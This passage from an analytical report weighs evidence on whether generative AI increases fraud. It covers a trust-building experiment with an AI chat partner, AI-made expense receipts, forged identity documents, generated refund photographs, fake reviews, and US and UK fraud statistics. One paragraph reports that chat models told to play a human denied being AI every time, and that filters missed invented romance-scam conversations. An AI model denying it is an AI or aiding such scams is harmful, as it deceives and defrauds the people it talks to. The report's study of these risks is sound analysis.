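Gressel and colleagues then tested whether software could build trust. They recruited volunteers from a university and its contacts for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two new acquaintances for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. One acquaintance was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI system. The human acquaintances had six hours of training, and both they and the AI system followed a plan drawn from real scam manuals. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

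Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the app that the AI partner suggested and four (18%) installed the one that the human suggested. Because the same volunteers dealt with both partners, the usual test of statistical significance counts only people who complied with one partner and refused the other. By that test, the gap would be significant only if all four who complied with the human had also complied with the AI. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own excuse, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.

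The volunteers also rated the AI partner higher overall on questionnaires about trust and closeness. This evidence is stronger, since chance alone would produce so large a difference only 0.7% of the time. The volunteers also sent the AI partner 70% to 80% of their messages.

The AI seems to have won by being more attentive, since it can't have seemed more human than a real person. One volunteer called it "a very good listener", and it got back in touch when a conversation lapsed. The human partners were university staff who did this as part of their regular work, with less practice than a real scammer and much less at stake. Gressel and colleagues accept that the comparison probably understates what a criminal group's own workers can do. The safest reading is that the software was at least as good as briefly trained beginners.

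Several volunteers briefly suspected the AI partner, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. When they were told afterwards that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the volunteers may also have noticed real differences all along and had no reason to act on them. Either way, being able to identify the machine when asked did not protect people who weren't already wondering whether they were talking to one.

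The ethical safeguards made the test much milder than the fraud. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, kept the conversations platonic, watched the messages for signs of trouble and explained the experiment afterward. The volunteers had also promised to keep talking, whereas most strangers who get a "wrong number" text never reply. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, so the results cover only people willing to continue. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than handing over savings, so the 46% does not estimate how many people would do that.

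The researchers also checked whether AI companies' safeguards would interfere. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told to play a human character, denied being an AI every time the researchers asked. The researchers also ran three content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and the filters correctly identified none. One of the filters had caught 98% of invented tax scams, which contain threats and demands, but a friendly message about somebody's day contains nothing for a filter to flag. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

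The experiment doesn't cover the last stage, when a senior operator asks for money. Insiders consistently said that their groups kept this stage for their best people because a mistake would waste weeks of work. If those operators already have as many prepared victims as they can handle, software that prepares more would save the group wages without adding much to victims' losses. But managers set strict quotas for lower-level workers and enforced them with threats, which suggests that they wanted more victims than they were getting.

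## What companies see in receipts, identity documents, refund claims and reviews

Companies that check receipts, identity documents and refund claims see real attempts to steal, which experiments with volunteers don't include, and they see far more submissions. But they count only the fakes they catch, and most of them sell detection software, so they benefit when customers worry about fakes.

### Expense receipts

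The clearest record of a switch to AI-generated receipts comes from AppZen, whose software checks employees' expense claims. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), AI tools made none of the fake receipts AppZen flagged in March 2025 and 70.8% of them by mid-May 2026. The share was about 14% in September 2025, according to Criddle's *New image-generating AIs are being used for fake expense reports* (2025).

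The sums involved are small. Over twelve months AppZen caught 1,471 AI-made receipts, which 745 employees at 174 companies had submitted to claim $148,143, or about $100 a receipt, $199 an employee and $850 a company. CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* quotes Kunal Verma, AppZen's co-founder, as saying that fakes of all kinds are still "an extremely small percentage" of the receipts employees submit. A few customers also strongly affect the figures. *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* (Thrift, 2026) reports that one very large American company accounted for 340 of the receipts and $34,953 of the claims, nearly a quarter of each.

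Some of the rise from zero in the series may reflect a better detector. AppZen began building a tool to detect AI-made receipts only after its chief executive, Anant Kale, saw social media posts about them, according to The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Still, the true share in March 2025 was probably close to zero. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator that month, and several expense platforms date the jump in AI-made receipts from then.

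The share of fakes made with a given technology doesn't measure the volume of fraud, as digital counterfeits of banknotes showed. The most useful figure on volume is in The Star's article, which says that AppZen was catching about 30% more fake receipts of all kinds than in May 2024. It also says that AI had made about 30% of them, twice the share that Criddle gives for the same month. The shares may differ because one covers only receipts and the other covers all fraudulent documents.

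The table sets the number of fakes caught in May 2024 at 100 and works out what each share would imply.

| | AI-made fakes | Other fakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| September 2025, if AI made 30% | 39 | 91 | 130 |
| September 2025, if AI made 14% | 18 | 112 | 130 |
| May 2026 (70.8%), if other fakes stayed at 91 | 221 | 91 | 312 |
| May 2026 (70.8%), if the total stayed at 130 | 92 | 38 | 130 |

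If the 30% share is right, other fakes fell by 9 while AI-made ones rose by 39, so most of the AI-made receipts were additional. If the 14% share is right, the number of other fakes kept growing, and there is no sign of substitution. But AppZen may have caught more fakes because it had more customers or better software. In that case, the real increase was smaller, and a larger share of the AI-made receipts replaced other fakes.

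As the last two rows show, the 70.8% could mean that the number of fakes more than doubled in eight months, or that number could have stayed the same while over half of the people using older methods switched tools.

There were already plenty of ways to fake a receipt before AI. Schneier, in *Faking Receipts with AI*, recalls a British company that sold false receipts to people hiding affairs, at a time when making one took special paper and printers. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* says that websites for making fake receipts have been a problem for years, and AppZen claimed in publicity for a webinar that the four most popular produced over 3.5 million receipts in six months. Many of those may never have reached an employer. Still, before 2025 anyone could get a passable receipt without knowing how to edit an image, so the harm threshold for this abuse was probably not far above what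 such a website charged.

The size of the claims is better evidence that something new is happening. AI-made receipts averaged $101, against $182 for fakes made from templates, and half were for $32 or less. Employers often approve claims that small without checking them. The offender's calculation predicts small claims like these when forgeries cost almost nothing. If the averages apply to May 2026, AI-made receipts made up 71% of the fakes but only about 57% of the money claimed.

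The 745 employees averaged two receipts each, so the typical one doesn't fit Verma's description of a change from a single large fake to "a pile of tiny ones nobody bothers to review". At one Fortune 10 company, 41% of offenders were repeat offenders, so most were caught with a single fake. Some people do fit the description, such as an employee of a European optical retailer who submitted 45 fakes in 15 expense reports. A few large claims also pull up the average. One telecom employee in Australia claimed $12,900 with 11 receipts, almost 9% of the value of everything AppZen found.

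AppZen's software first looks for claims that don't fit the employee's role or the time of day, then checks those for signs of AI, such as the same waiter's name on several restaurant receipts. Somebody who invents one plausible lunch on a real business trip would be hard to catch this way, so the people AppZen catches probably cheat more often, or more clumsily, than those it misses. If AI-made fakes are harder to spot than template ones, the 70.8% figure is also too low.

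Other errors make the fraud look larger than it was. Kale says employees commonly make their first fake to replace a lost receipt for something they really bought, so part of the $148,143 was money their employers owed them. False alarms would also inflate the count.

Other companies' figures are hard to reconcile. Expensify told the New York Times that it detects hundreds of AI-made receipts a month among millions, which is very roughly one in 10,000. SAP Concur said that its auditing tool flagged about 1% of the receipts it examined as potentially AI-made, about a hundred times Expensify's rate. Much of the gap may be because SAP Concur's figure includes receipts that were only suspected of being AI-made. Ramp, a financial technology company, said its new software flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices in 90 days. That total isn't comparable with the figures for AI-made receipts,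 though news reports often quote them together, because invoices are suppliers' bills, usually for much larger amounts than expense receipts, and Ramp's total isn't limited to AI-made documents.

Checkers also disagree about how good the fakes are. SAP Concur's Chris Juneau tells customers not to trust their eyes. Ian Pay, head of data analytics at the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, says in its *Expenses fraud* (2025) that no AI-made receipt he has seen would genuinely fool him. Pay has no detection software to sell, but he would have taken any fake that did fool him for an ordinary receipt.

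The largest expense frauds don't seem to depend on AI. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about the largest workplace fraud each has recently investigated. About 13% of the latest cases involved inflated or invented expenses, with a median loss of $50,000. These cases aren't typical, but their median loss is about four times the most that AppZen has found any one person claiming with AI-made receipts.

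### Employees who admit to faking receipts

Surveys should pick up fakes that software misses. Emburse, which sells expense management software, paid a research agency to survey 1,000 professional employees in the United States and 1,000 in the United Kingdom online in May 2026. In Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026), 40% of the Americans admitted using AI to make a fake receipt for a business expense. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) gives 29% for the British and 34% overall.

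The survey's figure is far higher than AppZen's. If only 1,000 people at each of the 174 companies in AppZen's count claimed expenses, a third of them would be nearly 60,000 people, about 80 times as many as AppZen caught. Either the software misses almost all of these people, or the survey greatly overstates their share, or both.

There are good reasons to doubt the survey. Nine per cent of the professional employees surveyed said they had built their own AI tool for making fake receipts, which is hard to believe. People who take online surveys for a reward sometimes click through without reading, which inflates the figures for rare behaviour. Embarrassment may lead some respondents to hide what they did, but it seems unlikely that the true figure is even higher than nine per cent. The stated margin of error, three points either way, covers only random sampling error, not inaccurate answers.

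Emburse also describes its results inconsistently. According to the press release, 19% of Americans had invented a purchase and 15% had inflated the value of a real one. According to the other article, the same 19% had claimed more than they spent. Another 6% had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase, so even on Emburse's figures the share of Americans who used AI to take money they weren't owed was 34%, not 40%.

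Perk, a competitor, surveyed a more suitable group of 8,000 people in five countries who travel for work and file expenses at companies with at least 250 staff. Its *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026) also reports that 40% had submitted an AI-generated receipt at least once. But only 56% had ever misrepresented an expense by any method. If both figures describe the same people, about seven in ten of those who had ever cheated had used a technique that was barely a year old. Perk's figure for people who regularly submit AI-generated receipts, 8%, is easier to believe, though it still implies far more fakes than any software catches.

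Neither survey can show how much fraud is new. Emburse compared its results with those of 2024 and found that the share of Americans passing off personal purchases as business expenses had risen by 3 points, to 27%. But a different pollster ran the 2024 survey, with a different kind of sample. This kind of cheating also doesn't require AI, because a personal purchase comes with a real receipt.

Criddle reports that in SAP's research from July 2025, nearly 70% of finance chiefs believed employees were trying to falsify expenses with AI, but only about 10% were certain it had happened at their own company.

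### Identity documents and account opening

To open an account online, a customer usually photographs an identity document and then their own face, and software checks that the document looks genuine and the faces match. A criminal who gets past this check has an account that can receive stolen money. Florêncio and Herley describe how a shortage of accounts and people to move money through limits fraud. Good forgeries could ease that shortage, so they are potentially far more harmful than a false lunch receipt.

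So far, AI seems to account for very few of the forged documents that checkers find. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, found that the AI-assisted share of fake documents rose from 0% to 2% in 2025. Meanwhile, the overall rate of identity fraud fell from 2.6% to 2.2%, still above the 2023 rate of 2.0%.

Sumsub's headline figure was a 180% rise in "sophisticated" fraud, meaning attacks that combine several techniques. This is the growth in their share of identity fraud, from 10% to 28%. The number of such attacks grew more slowly because there was less fraud overall, as the table shows. The table assumes that the fraud rate is a percentage of all checks.

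| Per 10,000 checks | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attacks | 26 | 62 | +137% |
| Other attacks | 234 | 158 | −32% |
| All attacks | 260 | 220 | −15% |

Sumsub interprets the fall in detected fraud as a sign of fewer but more professional operations, but detected fraud would also fall if forgeries had improved enough to get through. If fraud had stayed at 260 per 10,000 checks, and Sumsub had caught all of it in 2024, about one attack in seven would have gone undetected in 2025. Neither Sumsub nor its competitors can rule this out from their own counts. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, for example, says that a lower fraud rate just means fewer simple attacks make it through.

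Companies may record some successful forgeries as other kinds of fraud. According to Financial IT's *Fraudsters Turning to EU and from Traditional Forgery to AI-Generated Docs*, Sumsub found that 76% of fraud happens after the customer has passed the initial checks, and its examples include moving stolen money. If someone opened an account with a perfect forgery and used it to move stolen money, it would look like a money mule's account, and the company might never recheck the document.

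AI forgery sounds much more common when companies report its growth rate instead of its share of all fakes. Fintech News Switzerland reports that Veriff, another seller of identity checks, found digitally presented media 300% more likely to be AI-generated or altered in 2025 than in 2024. ASIS International (2026) cites a third company, Shufti, which projects that deepfake identity fraud will grow by 495% in 2026. Even growth at that rate would raise AI-assisted forgeries from Sumsub's 2% of fake documents to only about 11%, if the number of other fakes didn't change.

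Even the older kinds of forgery don't follow a trend steady enough to forecast from. Entrust's 2025 report put digital forgeries, meaning documents altered or created on a computer, at 57% of document fraud, up 244% in a year, according to Biometric Update. Koch, who leads an AI team at Entrust, pointed to this shift from physical fakes to digital ones in *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025). In the next edition, which covers more than a billion checks between September 2024 and September 2025, digital forgeries were just over a third of the total and physical counterfeits 47%, as Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI and Deepfakes Drive Digital Forgeries and Biometric Fraud* reports. Criminals may have gone back to physical fakes because software had become good at catching digital ones, or Entrust may have gained different customers or changed its categories.

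Koch's main argument, that generative AI won't cause a "fraud apocalypse", is fairly persuasive, though Entrust has an interest in reassuring its customers. Criminals could already buy document templates and fill them in with Photoshop. In 2024 an underground service called OnlyFake was selling identity documents that it claimed were AI-made. Koch also disputes one of Ferrara's reasons for expecting more fraud, that criminals can simply produce versions until one works. Repeated attempts with similar faces or documents stand out, and someone whose near-perfect image fails has little idea what to improve.

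An offender also has to get a convincing image to the checker. Many apps accept only pictures taken live, so the offender has to trick the app into treating a prepared image as if the phone's camera had taken it, which Entrust calls an injection attack. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) reports that such attacks rose 40% in a year and that one in five attempts to defeat the face check involved deepfakes. If getting the image into the app is what limits this fraud, better images alone should add little to it, and phone makers can do more about it than people who study pictures.

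Criminals may also use AI more against the face check than the document check, because someone with a stolen but genuine document needs only a matching face. *'Sophisticated fraud' up 180% globally and UK deepfake attacks double, warns Sumsub* reports that edited or forged documents made up one in five fraudulent attempts in Europe in 2025. If 2% of those forgeries were AI-assisted, about one fraudulent attempt in 250 would involve an AI-assisted document.

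### Refund claims backed by generated photographs

Online shops are an easier target, because many never compare the photograph with the object. On Chinese platforms such as Taobao and Pinduoduo, a buyer can often get a refund without returning the goods, a policy meant to save the cost of shipping back a cheap or perishable item. The platform decides whether to grant the refund, and the merchant usually bears the loss. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who handle complaints for merchants and 13 who handle them for platforms, one of whom had done both jobs.

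Buyers reportedly sent generated or altered pictures of mouldy durians, cracked shoes and a phone case snapped in half. One merchant found that the same doctored photograph had been used in claims against four shops at once.

Before AI, some buyers ripped clothes or smashed mirrors and then asked for refunds. A buyer who broke a mirror got the money back but lost the mirror, so there was no profit. A buyer who sends a generated picture of a broken mirror can get the refund and keep the mirror. Image editing made this possible years ago for people with the skill, but now, as one merchant said in the interviews, "everyone can just give an instruction". This suggests that AI is adding to refund fraud rather than just replacing older methods, since most people who can now commit this kind of fraud had little to gain from it before.

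A buyer whose claim fails also loses almost nothing and still has the goods. Another merchant said these buyers are betting that nobody can tell.

Better pictures don't help with every claim. One platform worker said that refund requests of up to 20 yuan, less than $3, are basically approved directly because examining them would cost more. A fruit seller complained that a single sentence is often enough to trigger a refund. Poor imitation never limited fraud in such claims. But platforms examine expensive items closely, and three colleagues may discuss a doubtful claim for a luxury item. Generated photographs should matter most for claims between these extremes, where a platform wants evidence but has no time to question it.

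Merchants and platform workers have responded mainly by asking for photographs from other angles, or a video, because separately generated pictures of one object tend to differ in their details. One platform worker said that people who are asked for a few more pictures and videos "usually cannot fabricate" them. These requests may stop working as video generators improve. Other merchants check whether the damage is physically plausible. One rejected a claim about a detached zip because the part was sewn in so deeply that it couldn't have come off a new garment.

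A more lasting response is to offer a return or an exchange, which replaces the appearance check with an inspection of the goods. One merchant says suspicious buyers turn this down because they want money. But the offer works only if the goods are worth shipping, and the fruit seller makes about one yuan on an order. Buyers also mostly refuse to film themselves opening a parcel, but this is weak evidence of fraud because many of them must be honest people who didn't think of filming or had already thrown the fruit away.

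Merchants often pay even when they are suspicious. Of the 17 merchants, 12 complained that proving their case took far more effort than making a claim, and 11 described efforts to protect their ratings. Some had won appeals, but only with extensive evidence that included surveillance footage of the parcel being packed.

Nobody in the study had a reliable way of knowing which claims were false. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues that they recognised some fakes only after the same thing had happened repeatedly, so they must have missed others. They must also have blamed AI for some real defects. One platform worker suspected a picture because the cracks in an eggshell looked too regular. Zhang and colleagues did not measure any claims, and they recruited people who had dealt with refund fraud, so the interviews show how the fraud works but not how common it is. They cite an international survey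 in which 57% of merchants said refund and policy abuse had increased over the past year, but that figure covers all methods of abuse, not only those that use AI.

### Reviews

Many buyers who make these refund claims threaten to leave a bad review. One merchant said a single negative review costs more than selling several items brings in, so it makes sense to give 10 yuan to a buyer who demands it. Buyers also threaten to post the generated photograph with the review, and a shop can lose search ranking even when the platform has labelled the picture as AI-made. These buyers get money without making a sale or stealing an account, and their threat depends more on how the platform scores shops than on whether other shoppers believe the picture.

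Free machine-written text saves little for sellers who pay real customers to post positive reviews, since the writing was never the main cost. It should be more useful to sellers who can afford only the cheapest reviews. If Amazon's filters caught those reviews by their clumsy language, these sellers can now get past that part of the check, though not past a check on the reviewer's account history.

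A platform that counts the fake reviews it has removed has the same problem as AppZen. Amazon was slow to delete the paid reviews that He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied, so a count taken after a month would have missed most of them. A sudden rise in removals could mean more fakes, better filters or a clear-out of old fakes.

Outsiders usually have only the text to go on, and readers do no better than chance at telling AI-written reviews from real ones. Detection software has its own problem when few reviews are AI-written. If a detector catches a share H of the AI-written reviews and wrongly accuses a share F of the rest, and the true share is s, it will report

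r = H × s + F × (1 − s)

If a detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, it will report that 6.7% of reviews are AI-written when the true share is 2%, and 5% when there are none. Anyone who knows the detection rate H and the false-positive rate F can calculate the true share s from the reported share r, using s = (r − F)/(H − F). But both rates change with each new AI model and with the kind of review, and an error of two percentage points in F shifts the estimate by about as much as the 2% being measured.

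Even an exact count of AI-written reviews would not show how many reviews are fake. A customer with poor English may ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint, and a paid reviewer may write a five-star review, without AI, of a product the seller paid for.

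## What fraud statistics and victim surveys show

Official loss figures, unlike companies' own counts, can include fakes that every checker missed, because fraud victims usually discover eventually that their money is gone, even if they never learn how the offender fooled them. But these figures depend on who reports a fraud and how the agency records it.

The fullest American figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and losses totaled $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time and found 22,364 (about 2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (about 4% of all losses).

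### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the label depends mainly on what victims notice and decide to mention.

Many victims must not realize that AI was used. Somebody who loses money to a well-written text message has no reason to bring up AI, and listeners in experiments could barely tell the best voice clones from real recordings. The scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI all used ChatGPT daily. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to groups that run such compounds. If chatbots are as common in the other compounds, AI played some part in about a third of all losses reported to the FBI, roughly eight times the official share. In most of that fraud, though, AI probably did work that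 people would otherwise have done.

The count can also be too high. A victim of a fake investment scheme may mention AI only because the scheme promised profits from an AI trading program. Someone who has read about voice cloning may assume that a caller used it. Complaints that mention AI account for 38% of the losses in the copyright and counterfeit goods category, and some of these may be disputes about AI-made copies rather than frauds. When the offender did use AI, the FBI counts the whole loss, even if AI supplied only a profile picture at the start of a romance scam that lasted for months.

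| Type of fraud | All losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI share of losses | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | 4,356 |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% | 135 |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% | 574 |
| Romance and family | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 626 |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% | 260 |
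| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% | 691 |

The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 AI-related complaints and $799 million. It should cover all 22,364 complaints, because staff can add the AI label only after choosing a type of crime. The FBI doesn't explain the gap, but even with it, investment fraud accounts for at least 71% of the AI total.

The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows that many investment victims don't realise how much AI was involved. The gap would be the same if most investment frauds involved no AI.

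In business email compromise, criminals get a company to send them a payment by posing as its boss or a supplier, or by breaking into a real email account. Only 135 of 24,768 such complaints mentioned AI, but the average loss in those was about $224,000, against $123,000 for the whole category. Companies probably investigate large thefts more thoroughly and so are more likely to find out how the criminals did it.

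The figure for cloned voices is very small. The FBI puts losses to "distress" calls, the grandparent scam and its variants, at just over $5 million in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission counted $41 million in losses to people posing as family or friends in 2018, before voice clones were cheap. The two agencies collect reports separately and define the fraud differently, so the gap doesn't prove that losses fell. But grandparent scams would need to be severely under-reported for voice clones to matter much in the national total.

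In the complaints, AI fraud does not appear to fall especially on older people. Those aged 60 and over suffered 39% of the AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all losses. They mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, perhaps because they are less likely to recognise it.

### Losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI has counted AI-related complaints for only one year, so there is no trend to measure yet. A rougher approach is to check whether total losses grew faster after convincing imitation became cheap, and whether they did so everywhere the same tools were available.

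| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, losses reported to the FBI | $4.2bn | $6.9bn | $10.3bn | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn |
| US, losses reported to the FTC | about $3bn | – | – | $10.0bn | $12.5bn | $15.9bn |
| UK, payments that victims were tricked into making | £421m | £583m | £485m | £460m | £484m | £576m |
| UK, payments made without the customer's approval | £784m | £730m | £727m | £709m | £744m | £703m |
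| England and Wales, fraud incidents in the crime survey | – | – | – | 3.2m | 4.2m | 4.5m |

The FTC's 2025 total comes from Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). The FTC figures for 2020 and 2023 are calculated from reported growth, including the fivefold rise in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. The two rows on UK payments come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The crime survey figures are for interviews in the year to the following March, except the last, which is for the year to June 2026.

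American losses were already rising steeply before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, and by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Growth might have slowed even more without generative AI, but the totals show no acceleration for AI to explain.

British criminals had the same tools and mostly worked in the same language, yet UK losses in 2025 were £1.28 billion, only 6% more than in 2022 and slightly less than in 2021. If crude imitation had been what limited fraud in general, losses should have jumped in both countries, unless something in Britain held them back.

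UK Finance adds up losses that its members have confirmed, while the FBI adds up losses that people choose to report, including almost $1.6 billion from victims outside the United States. Comparing their totals is therefore meaningless, though comparing their trends is still somewhat useful. Trends also differ between neighbours. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the value of fraudulent payments jumped in a single year while their number hardly rose.

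### Frauds that depend on impersonation

Better imitation should help offenders most when they pose as a particular person or organisation. UK Finance separates these frauds from those in which the victim pays the person they meant to pay, such as a dishonest seller.

In the first group, criminals pose as the victim's bank, the police, a supplier, a chief executive or some other trusted person or organisation. Victims lost £139 million to these frauds in 2025, less than a quarter of all the money that criminals tricked people into sending. In 2020 the share was over half and the amount was at least £210 million, so losses to these frauds have fallen by a third or more. Losses to criminals posing as chief executives, a fraud close to the false payment order considered earlier, were only £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. Losses to bank and police impersonators were the lowest since the figures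 began in 2020.

The second group consists of fake sales, fake investments, fake romances and fees paid in advance for something that never arrives. All four reached record highs in 2025, and victims lost a total of £437 million to them, 35% more than the year before.

These trends are hard to reconcile with the idea that poor imitation was what limited impersonation fraud in Britain. Losses fell while the tools for imitating a bank clerk improved greatly. UK Finance suggests that checks on the payee's name and warnings during a payment help catch these frauds, and neither depends on whether the caller sounds convincing. Name checks do less against investment scams, because the name on the account is the one the victim expects.

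Imitation may still matter in the frauds that grew. Fake investment schemes use invented profiles, websites and celebrity endorsements, which AI makes cheaper to produce. But UK Finance warns that victims of investment and romance fraud can take years to realise and report it, so some of the fraud recorded in 2025 took place in earlier years.

American consumer figures show a similar pattern. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as five years earlier, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Reports Imposter Scam Losses Hit $3.5 Billion in 2025*. Total fraud losses reported to the FTC grew fivefold over the same period, so impostors' share fell from over a third to just over a fifth.

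Losses to business email compromise barely moved either, rising from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025. A likely reason is that the stolen money can be hard to cash out, since victims usually pay through a bank, which can sometimes stop the payment if alerted in time. The FBI intervened in 3,900 thefts in 2025, many of them business email compromises, and got banks to freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. Victims reported these cases quickly, so the share frozen across all such thefts would be lower than this 58%.

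By contrast, losses to people posing as government officials almost doubled in the FBI's count, from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025. Only 0.8% of those complaints mentioned AI. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* reports that the FTC's figure for the same kind of fraud rose only 17%, from $789 million to $920 million. Both agencies were counting the same crime in the same country over the same period, so at least part of the FBI's increase probably reflects a change in which agency people reported to.

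### Payments that nobody can reverse

Cryptocurrency is another possible explanation for the American rise. No bank can recall a cryptocurrency payment, which makes it much easier for criminals to cash out. In 2025, complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, or 54%, of all losses reported to the FBI.

| Type of fraud | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | Growth | Share of 2025 losses involving cryptocurrency |
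|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | $70 million | $363 million | 417% | 79% |
| Tech support | $925 million | $2,135 million | 131% | 57% |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | 102% | 35% |
| Investment | $4,570 million | $8,649 million | 89% | 84% |
| Romance and family | $653 million | $929 million | 42% | 42% |
| Business email compromise | $2,947 million | $3,047 million | 3% | 3% |

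Frauds that rely more on cryptocurrency have mostly grown faster, though the correlation is loose and based on only six types of fraud. The AI share is a much worse predictor of growth. It is about 1% for both tech support fraud and business email compromise, but tech support fraud more than doubled while business email compromise hardly grew.

This supports Florêncio and Herley's view that the difficulty of moving money limits fraud. Better imitation seems to have added little to total losses when victims pay through banks, but losses have grown quickly where victims can send money that nobody can recall, with or without any mention of AI.

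Cryptocurrency can't explain all of the rise in losses. Losses involving it rose 22% in 2025, while all other losses reported to the FBI rose by about 30%. The FBI also applies the cryptocurrency label to any complaint that mentions virtual currency, so that label is as loose as the AI label. A victim might mention owning bitcoin without having paid the criminal in it.

### More fraud or more reports

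Reported losses are a small part of actual losses. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. On that estimate, people reported about 6.4% of what they lost. If that share had risen to 8%, reported losses would have grown by 25% with no increase in fraud, the same percentage by which they grew in 2024.

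Scaling up reported losses to allow for underreporting doesn't settle how much AI contributes to them. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's figures by about seven, which turns the $893 million of AI-related losses into $6.3 billion. That is reasonable only if victims of AI-related fraud report it as often as other victims do, and if the FBI labels AI-related cases accurately.

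The Federal Trade Commission received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Total losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss among those people fell by about 11%. Better imitation could produce this pattern by fooling more of the people whom scammers contact. The pattern could also come from a change in who reports, if people who spot a scam and lose nothing have become less likely to tell the FTC.

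The FTC receives fraud reports from other agencies, companies and consumer groups as well as from the public, and the mix changes. It added 70 such sources in 2025, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), and they may account for part of that year's rise from 2.6 million fraud reports to about 3 million. People known to be 60 or over filed about 1% of phishing complaints to the FBI in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Scammers' targets can't have changed that much in two years, so the FBI must have changed how it sorts complaints or records age.

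Counts of fraud reports can be misleading because reporting itself changes. British banks have had to refund many victims of authorised fraud since late 2024, which gives victims a better reason to report it. In British police data, the number of fraud reports that UK Finance passed to the national reporting service rose by 79% in the year to June 2026, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) attributes mainly to closer cooperation with UK Finance's members.

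### Asking a sample of the public

Surveys avoid most of these problems because interviewers ask people about fraud whether or not they reported it. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has asked about fraud in a comparable way since 2017. It found about 3.4 million incidents in the year to March 2017 and 3.2 million in the year to March 2024. There are no estimates for the two pandemic years, when interviewers could not visit homes. More than a year after the release of ChatGPT, fraud was therefore no more common than it had been seven years earlier.

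Fraud then rose by 31% to 4.2 million incidents in the year to March 2025 and reached 4.5 million in the year to June 2026. Interviewers ask about the previous twelve months, so the latest figure includes crimes from as far back as July 2024.

Bank records support the survey. The number of British cases in which criminals used stolen card details to buy things remotely rose by a third in 2024, from 2.13 million to 2.83 million, and by another 13% in 2025. The survey and the bank records are independent, and both show a jump of about a third at about the same time, so the number of frauds almost certainly rose.

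Most of these frauds were small. The average remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, so UK losses barely rose while cases reached a record. According to the ONS, about 3 million of the 4.2 million incidents in the year to March 2025 involved a loss, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those.

Cheap, convincing imitation should lead offenders to commit more small frauds, but a rise in small frauds can also have other causes. UK Finance reports that criminals increasingly trick people into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send to approve a purchase, and AI could help write those messages. But UK Finance also says the passcodes have reduced the average loss per case, which would push criminals towards many small thefts even without AI. Remote purchase cases grew by 69% between 2016 and 2021, before criminals had chatbots to help them. Neither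 the survey nor the banks record whether the offender used AI.

The survey also leaves out people living in care homes and crimes against businesses, so it can't detect a rise in false expense claims or business email compromise. The UK's National Fraud Database covers some frauds against companies. Identity fraud there rose 9% in the first half of 2026, but cases involving false identities fell 35%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). Better forgeries should have helped fraudsters most with false identities, but, as with Sumsub's counts, detected cases may have fallen without a fall in attempts.

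### A jump in scam reports when ChatGPT came out

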